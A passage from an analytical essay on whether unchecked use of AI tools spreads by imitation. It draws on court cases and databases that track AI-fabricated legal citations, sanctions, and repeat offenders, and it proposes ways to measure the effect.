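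The analyst's office meets two of these conditions, since it is small and people make few checks. But it is much easier to tell a chatbot that invents one citation in twenty from a nearly perfect one than to tell Zollman's treatments apart. The office would probably do better to collect more checks before deciding than to stop people from sharing their results. In a second set of simulations, published in 2010, Zollman found that groups benefited when members started with strong opinions, because they kept trying different things for longer. A stubborn colleague who keeps checking footnotes after everyone else has stopped could help the office in the same way.

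### Invented citations in court

Court filings offer an unusually good public record of unchecked AI use, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes and judges write down what they find. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison predicted that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that prediction naive two years later, in a post titled *AI Hallucination Cases*.

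Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented AI content, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It doesn't try to count every fake citation. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) gives totals of 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

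A running total can only go up, so the quarterly figures show the trend better. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there were ever very many cases, all things considered.

Part of the decline may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the database was growing by five or six cases a day in December 2025, so it should have reached about 775 by the end of that year. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, subtracting them from the latest total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so about 170 of those must have been added late. Some from this autumn probably will be too.

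The figures for American lawyers show no decline so far. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted 256 cases involving lawyers between January and 27 July 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 361 for the year by 12 October. Together, these counts imply about 37 cases a month up to late July and just over 40 a month afterwards, although late additions and differences in counting could explain the rise.

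Even a real fall in cases wouldn't show that lawyers had started checking. In the illustrative model, cutting the error rate from 4% to 1% raises the share of people with the habit from 75% to 94%, but the number of errors they let through falls by more than two-thirds. Better AI models could therefore reduce fake citations while unchecked use spreads. They might also make subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found leading legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, even though these tools look up sources before they answer.

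### Penalties and warnings

Langham describes an ongoing crackdown on fake citations, but her own figures for the United States show judges punishing a smaller share of cases.

| Year | Cases | Cases with a monetary sanction | Referrals to disciplinary bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37 | – | – |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

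People who represent themselves made up 59% of the cases in 2025 and 61% in 2026, so a change in who gets caught doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to a fine. Judges may also have become used to the problem or begun to see less serious examples of it. Among the American lawyers who had to pay, Vaquill found a median of $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees.

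Getting caught doesn't always stop a lawyer from citing made-up cases again. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised it wouldn't happen again, and then broke his promise. The state's supreme court sanctioned him. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found five lawyers with more than one case. One had four within 30 days, but he may have written all four filings before anyone challenged the first.

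The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained in February that fake citations had become an even greater problem despite news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and pleas from judges. Pfefferkorn noted dozens of new cases after the American Bar Association issued formal guidance on generative AI in July 2024. These warnings weren't enough, but they may still have helped, because nobody knows how many fake citations there would have been without them.

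Many of the people who needed the warnings probably never heard them. Someone who represents himself in a dispute with his landlord doesn't take courses for lawyers, and may never go to court again. He also has less reason to fear a large fine. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on such people. Warnings might work better in the databases where people look up cases. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases represent invented citations that appear in court decisions. A clear label in the database could stop a reader from copying a fake citation, even if she never follows legal news.

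### Was it copying?

Copying could explain why American cases rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025. A habit would grow that fast if *b* exceeded *g* by only 0.05 a week. But several other explanations also fit these figures.

More people were using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase of a fifth is far too small to explain a 14-fold rise in cases. But summer associates are the wrong group to measure, because about 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Use may have grown much faster among small firms and people without a lawyer.

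Fortune (2026) reports that one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained at least one fake reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Because these are rates, an increase in the number of papers can't explain the rise, but researchers' growing use of AI could, even if those who used it were as careful as before.

Courts also got better at finding fakes. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the rise, because people would then have found more cases from earlier years too. That objection seems weak, since hardly anybody checks the citations in a closed case. Charlotin started collecting cases only in 2025, which probably also made recent ones easier to find. Opposing lawyers now have more reason to look for fakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a judge who ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the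 lawyers who had exposed him. In a post that quotes the ABA Journal, Currier (2026) notes that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to spot their opponents' fake citations. Better detection can't explain why cases fell in 2026, though. If judges and lawyers were looking harder and still found fewer fakes, the fall is more likely to be real.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers in small practices as overworked and short of support, so AI must look like a godsend to them. Large firms may also have staff who catch a fake citation before it reaches a judge. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. These workers could be learning carelessness from one another, or each could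 have noticed separately that mistakes have no consequences.

The biggest problem with explaining these cases by imitation of colleagues is that most of the people involved have no colleagues. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's count. In the United Kingdom, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves. These people may have learned to use chatbots from friends or from strangers online, but they can't have picked up the habit by watching colleagues. Lee warns that his figures don't show which groups make more mistakes, but they do suggest that unchecked use can become common without workplace imitation.

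### What would show copying at work

Researchers would first need to run an automatic citation checker on a random sample of all filings, including those nobody challenged, to estimate how common fake citations are. If fakes were about as common as in recent biomedical papers, a sample of 30,000 filings would contain roughly 100 fakes. That might be enough to track the overall rate, but studying how the habit spreads would take many more.

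Researchers would also need to know who worked with whom, and when. If lawyers copy one another, a careful lawyer who joins a careless team should become less careful, and a careless one who joins a careful team should improve. Researchers could better rule out homophily and shared work by studying firms that assign trainees to supervisors at random, and by comparing trainees with the same workload and AI tool.

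Researchers could use court penalties to test whether warnings spread. Many American courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges punish fake citations more harshly than others. If former colleagues of fined lawyers become more careful than former colleagues of lawyers who were only mildly rebuked, the warning probably spread from the fined lawyers to their colleagues. News coverage could have the same effect, so the comparison should also include lawyers who read the same news but don't know any of the punished lawyers.

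Data from inside AI tools would be better still, since counts of fake citations leave out every unchecked answer that was right. Biswas suggests using records of AI-assisted work to estimate how often people check, how this depends on what they see their peers do, and how their trust changes afterwards. The same records could be used to estimate *b* and *g*, which nobody seems to have measured for unchecked use.

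### When copying helps

If warnings spread faster than the habit of not checking, copying corrects misplaced unchecked use faster than experience alone. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and *b* is still 0.2. Unchecked use then falls from 75% of the office to 10% in about 18 weeks. It would take 40 weeks if nobody copied anyone and people learned only from the errors they found themselves.

But the same warnings would do harm if only 2% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, because they would spread a check that takes three minutes and saves an average of 2.4 minutes. Copying improves calibration only when the habit that spreads faster is also the better one for the task. This is more likely when colleagues can see the errors as well as the time saved, and when they use the same system for similar work. Somebody also has to keep checking, or nobody will find new errors to warn others about. Zollman (2010)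 found that conformity makes groups more reliable in some settings, and that some ways of reducing it don't help even where it does harm.

The wording of a warning matters too. If the analyst tells her colleagues that the chatbot made up three of the eleven citations in her market report, they know to check the citations in their own reports, but they may go back to building spreadsheets by hand if she tells them that nobody can trust AI.
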